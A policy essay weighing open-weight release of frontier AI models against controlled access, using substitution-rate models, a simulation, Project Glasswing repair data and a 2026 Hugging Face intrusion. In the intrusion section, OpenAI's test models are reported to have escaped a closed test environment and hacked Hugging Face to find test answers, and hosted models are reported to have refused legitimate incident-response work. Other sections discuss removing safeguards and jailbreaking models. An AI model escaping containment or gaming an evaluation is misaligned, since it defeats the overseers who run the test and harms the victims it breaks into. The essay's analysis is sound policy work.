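Officials can download and test a public substitute, but a secret one is much harder to confirm. They may therefore be unable to tell when an adversary already has a substitute, which is when the case for release is strongest. An intelligence agency that knows a rival has stolen a model might not say so, because that could reveal its source. A developer would then have to decide about release without knowing whether the rival has the model.

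The first example can also include the harm from wrongly assuming that the state has a substitute. Suppose that release would let a state without a substitute do 0.50 of extra harm a year. If that state would never find one, the extra harm would total 1.43 over all future time. Release is better by 0.19 if the state does have a substitute, so officials should be at least 87% sure that it does before they publish.

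Officials can be much less sure that the state already has a substitute if it would soon find one anyway, because the extra harm lasts only until its search succeeds. At Commey's rate of 0.95 per year, the discounted total of that harm falls from 1.43 to 0.38, and officials need to be only 50% sure. Evidence that rivals are close behind can therefore partly replace evidence that the state already has a secret model.

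### The Hugging Face incident

In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, a defender used a public substitute, GLM-5.2, for work that leading hosted models had refused. The attack began on 9 July. The intruder got in through the system that processes datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The attack ended on 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

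An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts helped staff notice the intrusion. They then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Most of its actions had failed, but the log contained false trails, and staff needed to find and replace every credential the intruder had touched.

When staff sent the log to hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a fuller account published on 27 July, first identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini reports that they refused a large part of the work.

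Hugging Face says that AI analysis, which its staff completed with GLM-5.2, let them do in hours what would usually take days. Because staff ran the model locally, the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, just over three weeks before the attack began.

Hugging Face did not know at first who the intruders were. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that they were its own models under test. The models had escaped a test environment that was supposed to be closed and broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, says the company never intended to release the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI had connected its models to the intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

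The incident closely matches the argument about existing substitutes in one respect. The intruder had a capable model with reduced safeguards. Safeguards made the defenders' model refuse requests, which slowed them down and did nothing to stop the attack. A state with a stolen or home-built model would be in the same position as the intruder, since it could remove any safeguards.

But the intruder was not a state, so the incident is no evidence that any state has an adequate substitute. OpenAI had also withheld the model most responsible from everyone outside the company, which did not prevent the intrusion, nor would publishing the weights have prevented it.

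Hugging Face had access to the hosted models, but their safeguards blocked this task. The provider could have solved the problem by relaxing the safeguards for a known defender. OpenAI did something similar afterwards by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, limited to a single case and with every action logged. Such measures could give defenders much of the benefit of release without anyone publishing the weights.

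The size of the loss is uncertain too. Commey notes that nobody has reported how often the hosted models refused, how long getting an exception would have taken, or how well another model would have done the same analysis. GLM-5.2 was available, so the refusals probably harmed Hugging Face far less than they would have without a public substitute.

The incident became part of the argument over restrictions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, who saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". This is a reasonable point about GLM-5.2's abilities when the adversary is a state that can run it. But it doesn't apply to opportunists who would put a harmful request to a public chatbot but would not set up a large model on their own servers. The word "handle"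 also leaves out differences in quality, since a US model may do the same task faster or more reliably.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that responders in the middle of an attack need tools that will not refuse to examine malicious code or risk getting their accounts flagged. Forlini points out that Delangue's business depends on open models, but the refusals support his argument whatever his motive. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

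Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the US models it had already tried. Sherman accepts that a Chinese model could contain a planted flaw. Running GLM-5.2 locally kept data from leaving the company, but would not have stopped a sabotaged model from overlooking evidence. That risk is a reason to test a model before relying on it, and testing is hard during an attack.

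Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it running on their own machines before they need it. Many hospitals could not afford the hardware, so they would have to share an installation or arrange in advance for a provider to lift its safeguards in an emergency.

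## What a restriction can still prevent

Even when one state has an adequate substitute for a restricted model, the restriction can still keep the capability from others who would misuse it, such as opportunists and states with fewer ways to get it. The restriction also lets the developer withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

### Opportunists

Commey puts opportunists' substitution rate close to zero, so release gives them almost the full usefulness of the model, however distant the date.

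The table gives an invented example for a date one year after the decision. In this example, the state finds substitutes at a rate of 3 per year and the defenders at 0.70 per year, and the model is equally useful to everyone.

| | Capability that release adds | Effect of one unit of capability | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.05 | 3 units of damage done | 0.15 done |
| Opportunists | 1.00 | 1 unit of damage done | 1.00 done |
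| Defenders | 0.50 | 2 units of damage prevented | 0.99 prevented |

Release causes 1.15 units of damage and prevents 0.99, so it does net harm. This holds even though the state accounts for very little of the damage, since it would almost certainly have had a substitute by then.

This result depends on opportunists hardly ever finding substitutes. If they found substitutes at a rate of 0.5 per year, release would add only 0.61 to their capability and would prevent 0.24 more units of damage than it caused.

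A rate near zero has become harder to defend. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, and several companies offer it as a hosted service. An opportunist therefore no longer always needs a rack of specialised chips to run a very large model.

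Some public models also rarely refuse harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

Opportunists are limited to what public models can do. If a restricted model is several months ahead of those, they can't use its extra capabilities until somebody publishes an equivalent. People who would only ever type a request into a chatbot may have to wait longer.

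### States with fewer routes

A secret substitute helps only the state that has it. Suppose one state has a secret equivalent and three others have hardly any AI industry. Each of the three has the rates used earlier for such a state: 0.05 for development, 0.1 for theft and 0.8 for foreign release.

After a year, each of the three has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute. Release adds nothing to the first state, but it adds 0.39 of the model's usefulness to each of those three, or 1.16 in total. If foreign developers stopped publishing weights, the total would be 2.58. An official who considered only the most advanced adversary would put both totals at zero.

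The three weaker states may also do less damage with the same capability, since they have fewer trained operators. Officials would have to judge this state by state. They would also have to judge criminal organisations case by case, some of which can afford to rent chips but have no national laboratory to supply them with a model.

### Losses that nobody can undo

According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are hosted models, so the companies can patch them. If they had published the weights, every existing copy would keep the weakness.

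Licences are a poor replacement for the power to withdraw a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

The loss matters because when a model is released, nobody knows everything it can do. Tse and colleagues warn that comparing a model with existing tools at that point does not settle how much harm it could do later, since users can train it further and weaken its safeguards. They give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose better reasoning made misuse more practical if its safeguards failed.

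The extra harm from being unable to withdraw a model depends partly on substitutes. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of being put to a new use that does one unit of harm a year. If the model is hosted, the provider notices after three months and withdraws it, whereas the harm continues indefinitely if the weights are public. With a discount rate of 0.35, the expected harm is 0.02 units for the hosted model and 0.29 for the open one, so being unable to withdraw the model adds about 0.26.

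If another developer publishes an equivalent model after a year, withdrawing the hosted model would achieve nothing from then on. The provider's power to withdraw it would be useful only from the third month to the twelfth, so the loss from giving up that power falls to 0.06. An expected foreign release therefore weakens the argument from irreversibility, but relying on this requires a confident forecast.

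Commey warns against counting the same harm twice. The one-time loss should include only harm that arises because a release is permanent, while ordinary misuse belongs in the yearly figures. Control can also cause lasting harm. An intruder might compromise the provider, a government might take political control of it, or one failure might cut off everybody who depends on the service. Commey's illustrative figures for the one-time loss are 0.38 for publishing a model with safeguards, 0.52 for publishing it without them and zero for control, but the zero is an assumption that may understate the lasting harm from control.

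### Cyber attacks and biological weapons

Evidence about states is more informative for some dangers than for others. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's approach to two of them. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's researchers expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to do more of what they already do. In biology, OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

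*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's similar worry about "people with minimal expertise". A government that wanted a biological weapon could hire virologists and build laboratories, so a model would probably help it less than a small group with neither. If a state gets its own copy of a biology model, we learn almost nothing about whether the small group can get one. Restricting such a model can therefore still be justified even if every hostile state is known to have an equivalent.

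The division isn't perfect, because amateurs matter in cybersecurity too, even if they are less likely to cause a catastrophe. For example, the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies was of doubtful skill.

A public substitute also weakens the case for restriction in biology, because novices can download it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model Beam with twelve others. On a test of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all thirteen models scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% would beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

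Answering questions is very different from making a weapon, so Reflection AI also tested people. Twenty participants with no scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert scored the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

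Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion. It had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models but not measure what either one added. The groups were also very small. If a quarter of novices could reach a score of 56 with Beam, a group of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. For a weapon that could start a pandemic, the rare participant who does well matters more than the average, and a trial of twenty people could easily miss such a person.

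The plans were also never tested in practice. The participants would still have had to obtain materials and carry out the work, and those obstacles would remain whatever happened to the model.

### How fast substitution must be for release to win

Commey combines these effects to work out how quickly the state must be able to find substitutes if release is to be better than control. The calculation uses a simplified version of the model, in which harm is proportional to capability.

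Under control, the state has a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted access that release would give it. At Commey's rate of 0.95 per year, the share is 73%. As the rate rises, the state gets more of the access anyway, and control achieves less. Let θ be the share at which the two policies are equally good. Setting λ/(λ + ρ) equal to θ and solving for λ gives the threshold:

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

Control is better when the state's substitution rate is below λ*, and release is better when it is above. The table uses Commey's discount rate of 0.35.

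| θ | Threshold rate λ* per year | Average wait at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 6.7 years |
| 0.6 | 0.525 | 1.9 years |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.6 months |
| 0.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 months |

θ is the yearly amount by which release would be worse than control if the state would never obtain a substitute, divided by the yearly harm the state would do with the capability. If the state would do 1.00 of harm a year and release would be worse by 0.60, θ is 0.6. The other 0.40 is the yearly benefit of release through everyone else, minus misuse by opportunists and the harm from irreversibility.

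When θ is 0.9, that gain is only a tenth of the harm the state could do. Release is then worthwhile only if the state would get nine-tenths of its access anyway, which requires it to wait less than four months on average.

The first example in the discussion of existing substitutes had a yearly gain of 0.20 and a one-time loss equivalent to 0.133 a year, which leaves a net gain of 0.067 a year. If the model would let a state without a substitute do 0.50 of harm a year, θ is 1 − 0.067/0.50, or 0.87. Release is better only if the state's average wait for a substitute is less than about five months.

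In UK tests, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If that lag were also the state's average wait, release would be better for any θ below 0.83 and control for any θ above 0.90. Between those values, the better choice would depend on the exact lag. Because the threshold rises steeply as θ approaches 1, small errors in estimating the other effects can matter more than a better estimate of the state's speed.

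Sometimes there is no threshold. If θ is 1 or more, release never becomes better than restriction, even against a state that already has the capability, because misuse by opportunists and lasting losses outweigh the other effects. Raising opportunistic harm in the example from 0.20 to 0.30 gives a θ of 1.07. If θ is zero or less, release is at least as good as restriction even against a state that would never find a substitute, because the benefits to everyone else exceed all the harm the state could do.

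Lowering the discount rate also raises the threshold. With θ still 0.9, the average wait has to be under 3.8 months at a rate of 0.35, but under 2.2 years at 0.05. A low rate gives the distant future more weight, so a delay of a few months counts for less.

### Safeguards that a state can remove

A developer that publishes weights still has to decide whether to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Such safeguards can deter opportunists, though they also hinder legitimate users somewhat. The safeguards don't reduce the harm that a state does, because its engineers can remove them.

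In Commey's simplified model, publishing with safeguards is better than publishing without them when

(δm − βfd − b)/ρ + L > 0.

| Term | Meaning | Commey's illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Yearly harm by opportunists if there are no safeguards | 0.62 |
| δ | Share of that harm the safeguards deter | 0.62 |
| d | Defenders' capability | 1.50 |
| f | Share of that capability lost to the safeguards | 0.13 |
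| b | Other yearly benefits lost | 0.06 |
| L | Reduction in the one-time loss | 0.14 |

The remaining term, β, is the harm that each unit of defenders' capability prevents. If β is set at 1 for illustration, the safeguards deter 0.384 of harm a year but reduce defence by 0.195 and other benefits by 0.060. This leaves a net gain of 0.129 a year, which is worth 0.37 in total, and adding the 0.14 gives 0.51 in favour of safeguards. They would be worth having as long as they deterred more than about a third of opportunistic harm.

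It is unclear whether real safeguards deter that much. One skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts thousands of open-weight models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed. An opportunist who knows about them can download one instead of the original. Deterrence is therefore likely to be strongest just after a release and to weaken as the modified copies spread.

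Opportunists can also switch to another model. Reflection AI gave thirteen models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should refuse. Three models refused more than 60% of them, including Beam, which refused 65%. None of the other ten refused more than 36%. Good safeguards on Beam will not stop somebody who is willing to try a second model, so one model's refusal rate cannot show how much misuse its safeguards prevent.

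Restrictions block some kinds of legitimate requests more often than others. Beam answered 97% of the harmless requests in the biology test but only 81.5% of those in a broader safety test, where it refused or redirected 89% of the harmful requests. Training it to refuse more harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones, and a later stage of training partly reversed both changes.

### Commey's simulation

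In the full model, harm rises faster as the gap between the state and the defenders widens, and no formula as simple as the threshold covers this case. Commey therefore used a computer to calculate welfare under four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window in which selected defenders get the AI model before its public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

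Commey varied thirteen inputs to the calculation, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the costs of irreversibility. Commey chose a range for each input, spread 2,048 combinations evenly across the ranges, and identified the policy with the highest welfare for each combination.

| Policy | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
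| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Safeguarded release won in 43.6% of the combinations. These percentages are not probabilities, because the calculation doesn't estimate how likely each combination is. It counts every part of a range equally, whether or not the true value could plausibly be there.

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose. Control won only 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed all the ranges, and 32.3% when Commey widened them, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. The wider ranges include more cases of severe misuse and slow substitution, where control does well. The shares changed without any new evidence about the world, so an official can't quote 18.3% as the chance that control is right.

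In 118 of the 642 combinations where the defender-first window ranked first, its winning margin was less than 0.01 units of welfare, compared with a typical margin of 0.23 across all combinations.

The simulation is more useful for finding which inputs matter. The next table shows control's share of wins when an input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
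|---|---|---|
| State's substitution rate relative to the defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Lasting losses under control | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Opportunistic misuse affects control's share about three times as much as the state's speed does. This comparison also depends on the chosen ranges, but it suggests that a debate only about how far behind China is could miss the larger question. Commey also kept some inputs fixed, including the discount rate, so the true uncertainty is greater than the three sets of ranges imply.

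### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion, its first open-weight models since 2019. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company first asked whether an adversary could train the larger model further until its capability in biology, chemistry or hacking was High, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The second question makes the assessment an early attempt to measure marginal risk before a release.

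Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had AI expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. This attacker falls roughly in the middle range of ability, where Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps most.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialised data, including laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

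The altered gpt-oss model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point. It was generally the best open-weight model in biology, but often by a small margin. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528. Before the extra training, another open-weight model performed at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests.

The hacking results were weaker. Extra training hardly helped, and without hints no model, o3 included, got through any of the simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They concluded that releasing the model would add only a small risk, and OpenAI released it.

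The comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same harmful training and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Some differences between models were also within the margin of error, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its model against a changing standard, by its own internal rules and without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. The changing standard is the more serious problem, because it would remain even if the test were perfect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the danger as a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases add up to a large one.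 If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the last is 2.6 times as risky as the starting point.

The target has moved a long way since then. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out between June and August 2026. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, with extra safety training because its weights are public, and Reflection AI released Beam the next day. Neither US model matches the best Chinese models on a widely used test of command-line tasks (Marshall 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November.

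Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its rules means no material increase in the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam had the highest score of the thirteen models on the pathogen test, but four others were within about a point of it. The models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 in 2025, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for Beam. The next developer can include Beam in its own comparison.

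Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, so that open models do not pass a dangerous level unnoticed through a series of small steps. A developer following this advice might have to withhold a model even though an equally dangerous one was already public. Withholding it would prevent very little harm unless other developers had kept to the same limit.

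## Giving selected defenders access first

As a compromise between withholding a model and publishing it, a developer can give it to vetted defenders first and to more people later. If this works, Microsoft fixes the flaws that the model finds in Windows, hospitals install the update, and a hostile state that gets an equivalent model a month later cannot use those flaws against the hospitals.

Early access protects defenders only if their repairs are in place before the state can use an adequate substitute and before the model's public release. A bank that received the model in April and was still testing its fixes in September would have gained no extra protection from five months of early access.

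### The chance of repairing in time

Commey gives the probability that a selected defender finishes before both deadlines:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the deployment rate, the chance per year that a defender still working on protection gets it running, so deployment takes 1/μ years on average. The window lasts τ years, and λ is the state's substitution rate, as before.

The chance that the defender finishes in a short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt) dt, and the chance that the state still has no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and summing over the window gives the formula. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that the defender would finish before the state if there were no time limit, and the other factor is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

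| Deployment rate μ | Substitution rate λ | Three-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (average 4.8 months) | 0.95 (average 12.6 months) | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 2.5 (average 4.8 months) | 2.4 (average 5 months) | 36% | 51% | 51% |
| 0.5 (average 2 years) | 4 (average 3 months) | 8% | 11% | 11% |

The top row uses Commey's illustrative rates. The bottom row is Commey's example of a nearly empty window, in which the state is eight times as fast as the defender and so wins eight races out of nine. However long the window is, the defender's chance can't exceed one in nine. Extending the window from one year to two adds about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas doubling the defender's deployment rate raises the chance from 11% to 20%.

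The middle row assumes that the state waits five months on average for a substitute, about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match Mythos 5. If a substitute always took exactly five months, the defender's chance would be 65% instead of 51%, because the state could never get one sooner. Time after the fifth month would then add nothing to the head start.

A long window can still be worthwhile because it also postpones misuse by opportunists and the irreversible loss from publishing the weights. With Commey's illustrative values, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years followed by safeguarded release, which does slightly better than immediate safeguarded release. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. If the head start were the only benefit and waiting had any downside, the best window would shrink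 towards zero as the state got faster.

The formula describes one typical deployment. Commey leaves out fixes that don't work, differences in how quickly defenders install fixes, and leaks from the organisations with access. These omissions make the window look better than it is. Commey also leaves out substitutes that excluded defenders find during the window, which makes the window look worse than it is.

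The chance that one defender fixes a flaw in time can also be a misleading guide to the security of a whole hospital. Suppose a hospital runs ten programs, each with a serious flaw, and each supplier independently has a 70% chance of getting its repair installed in time. On average, seven repairs will be installed in time, but there is a 97% chance that at least one flaw will remain.

### The older economics of disclosure

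Software security faced a similar problem long before AI. Someone who discovers a flaw can publish it at once, which warns users and presses the supplier to fix it but also shows attackers where to look. Keeping the flaw secret gives the supplier time, though perhaps little reason to hurry, and someone else may discover it meanwhile. In 2008 the economists Arora, Telang and Xu derived the delay before publication that is best for society. As Commey points out, the defender-first window has the same structure, with the state's search for a substitute in place of rediscovery and deployment by selected defenders in place of the supplier's patch.

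In the software industry, the discoverer of a flaw usually waits 90 days after finding it before publishing the details. If a patch appears sooner, the discoverer publishes about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A flaw patched on day 14 would become public around day 59.

The window formula can give excellent odds for a single flaw. If a supplier takes two weeks on average to write a patch (a rate of 26 per year) and other people rediscover such flaws at a rate of 0.5 per year, the supplier has a 98% chance of patching the flaw within 90 days and before anyone else finds it.

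The release of a model is harder to schedule than the publication of a flaw. Once everyone has installed the patch, the details of a flaw are nearly worthless to an attacker, so publication can wait for the patch. But a model can keep finding new flaws after defenders have repaired the old ones, and suppliers keep writing new code for it to search. A developer that waited until its model could find nothing more might never release it. A fixed release date would at least put pressure on defenders with early access, as the 90-day limit does on suppliers, but defenders without access would have to prepare for the same date without the model.

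### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic opened its defender-first programme on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and the companies already mentioned. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The model had already found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

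In June Anthropic added organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in water, power, healthcare and communications. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The number of flaws found grew quickly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. The partners' figures come from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large.

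The security expert Bruce Schneier was unimpressed by the early results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the defenders given early access had no real head start, because anyone could have used another model.

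The best evidence against him comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic reported in a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The model may not account for the whole increase, because the two searches covered different versions and may have involved different amounts of effort.

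Publishing the details of a flaw before users have installed a patch would help attackers, so Anthropic first publishes only a hash of each finding, a code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that anyone has repaired it.

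### How many flaws were repaired

The clearest public record of repairs covers open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed the 22 May figures to a mailing list of open-source security specialists. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
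| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Most of the possible flaws never reached a maintainer because people have to check them first. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without this check, so some of those may be false alarms.

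Critics use a lower figure for repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The security company compares this with all 37,966 possible flaws and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who cannot fix flaws nobody has told them about.

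VulnCheck's count of 217 comes from a ledger that covers only Anthropic's open-source work, but *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes it as the result of the whole project. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in one version of Firefox.

VulnCheck's claim that the ledger and the dashboard disagree is better supported. Its researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) had counted 202 fixes in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421, in an earlier analysis titled *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

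VulnCheck also takes the roughly 1,670 findings marked as duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings. Better evidence comes from Garrity's September analysis, which shows that maintainers had already patched, before Anthropic reported them, 18 of the flaws whose details were public.

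Claude also rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Of the findings both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A count of "serious" flaws based on the model's own ratings may therefore be much too high.

### How fast the repairs came

In May Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then. The average leaves out the flaws still waiting for a patch, so it understates how long patching takes.

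A rough estimate from the dashboard that includes the unpatched flaws puts the average wait for a patch at about two and a half years. Maintainers patched 532 flaws between 22 May and 2 November, a period of 0.45 years. The number reported but unpatched rose from 1,499 to 4,458 over that time, an average of about 2,980 if it rose steadily. Dividing 532 by 2,980 × 0.45 gives about 0.4 patches per unpatched flaw per year, and the average wait is the inverse of that rate.

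That is slower than the deployment rate in Commey's nearly empty window. At a rate of 0.4 per year, a reported flaw has a 12% chance of being patched within four months. About four months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, which finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5.

The rate for real and serious flaws is probably higher, because false alarms never get a patch, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers tend to deal with the worst flaws first. If most of the new reports arrived late in the period, the overall rate could be nearer 1. But the dashboard doesn't track whether users install the patches.

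Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, compared with 629 open-source patches in about seven months. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview. We don't know how serious the 2,100 flaws were, but the difference suggests that having staff to make repairs can matter more than having the best model.

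The effect on attacks is unclear. VulnCheck found attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Defenders may instead have repaired the flaws in time, or attackers may have exploited some undetected.

### Helping defenders make repairs

Several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP say they expect AI-assisted attackers to outpace defenders' patching in the near term. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

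Anthropic then began sending engineers to work with operators of critical infrastructure, and offered open-source projects free scans through OSS Scanner. The findings reach projects faster because no outside firm checks them first, but the maintainers have to check them instead. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

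Models can also write patches, but these patches would help more if people could trust them without review. The Hacker News cites research by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce security risks.

The US government is trying to coordinate the work. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found with AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to government agencies and companies that can act on them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* says it is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says it stems from an executive order and that industry participation is voluntary.

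A clearinghouse could save maintainers a lot of time. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a bank all found the same flaw, the maintainer could receive one checked report instead of three unchecked ones. But the clearinghouse would not give the maintainer more hours to write the patch. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports but, as Commey notes, gave no figures on repair times or harm prevented.

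It is also unclear who can use the system. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* notes that it was not open to the public and might be limited to government and critical infrastructure. Open-source providers take part, according to The Record, but a small software company may not have access. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for a hostile state. A government that runs its own hacking operations has some reason to keep a useful flaw secret.

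### Who gets access

By June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so at most one in a thousand of them had access.

Coverage is better than this ratio suggests, because the partners' software runs on many other people's machines. It is worst for software that few people use, such as a booking system that a small company wrote for three hospitals. A state interested in those hospitals could use its own model to search that system for vulnerabilities, and the company would have no model as good.

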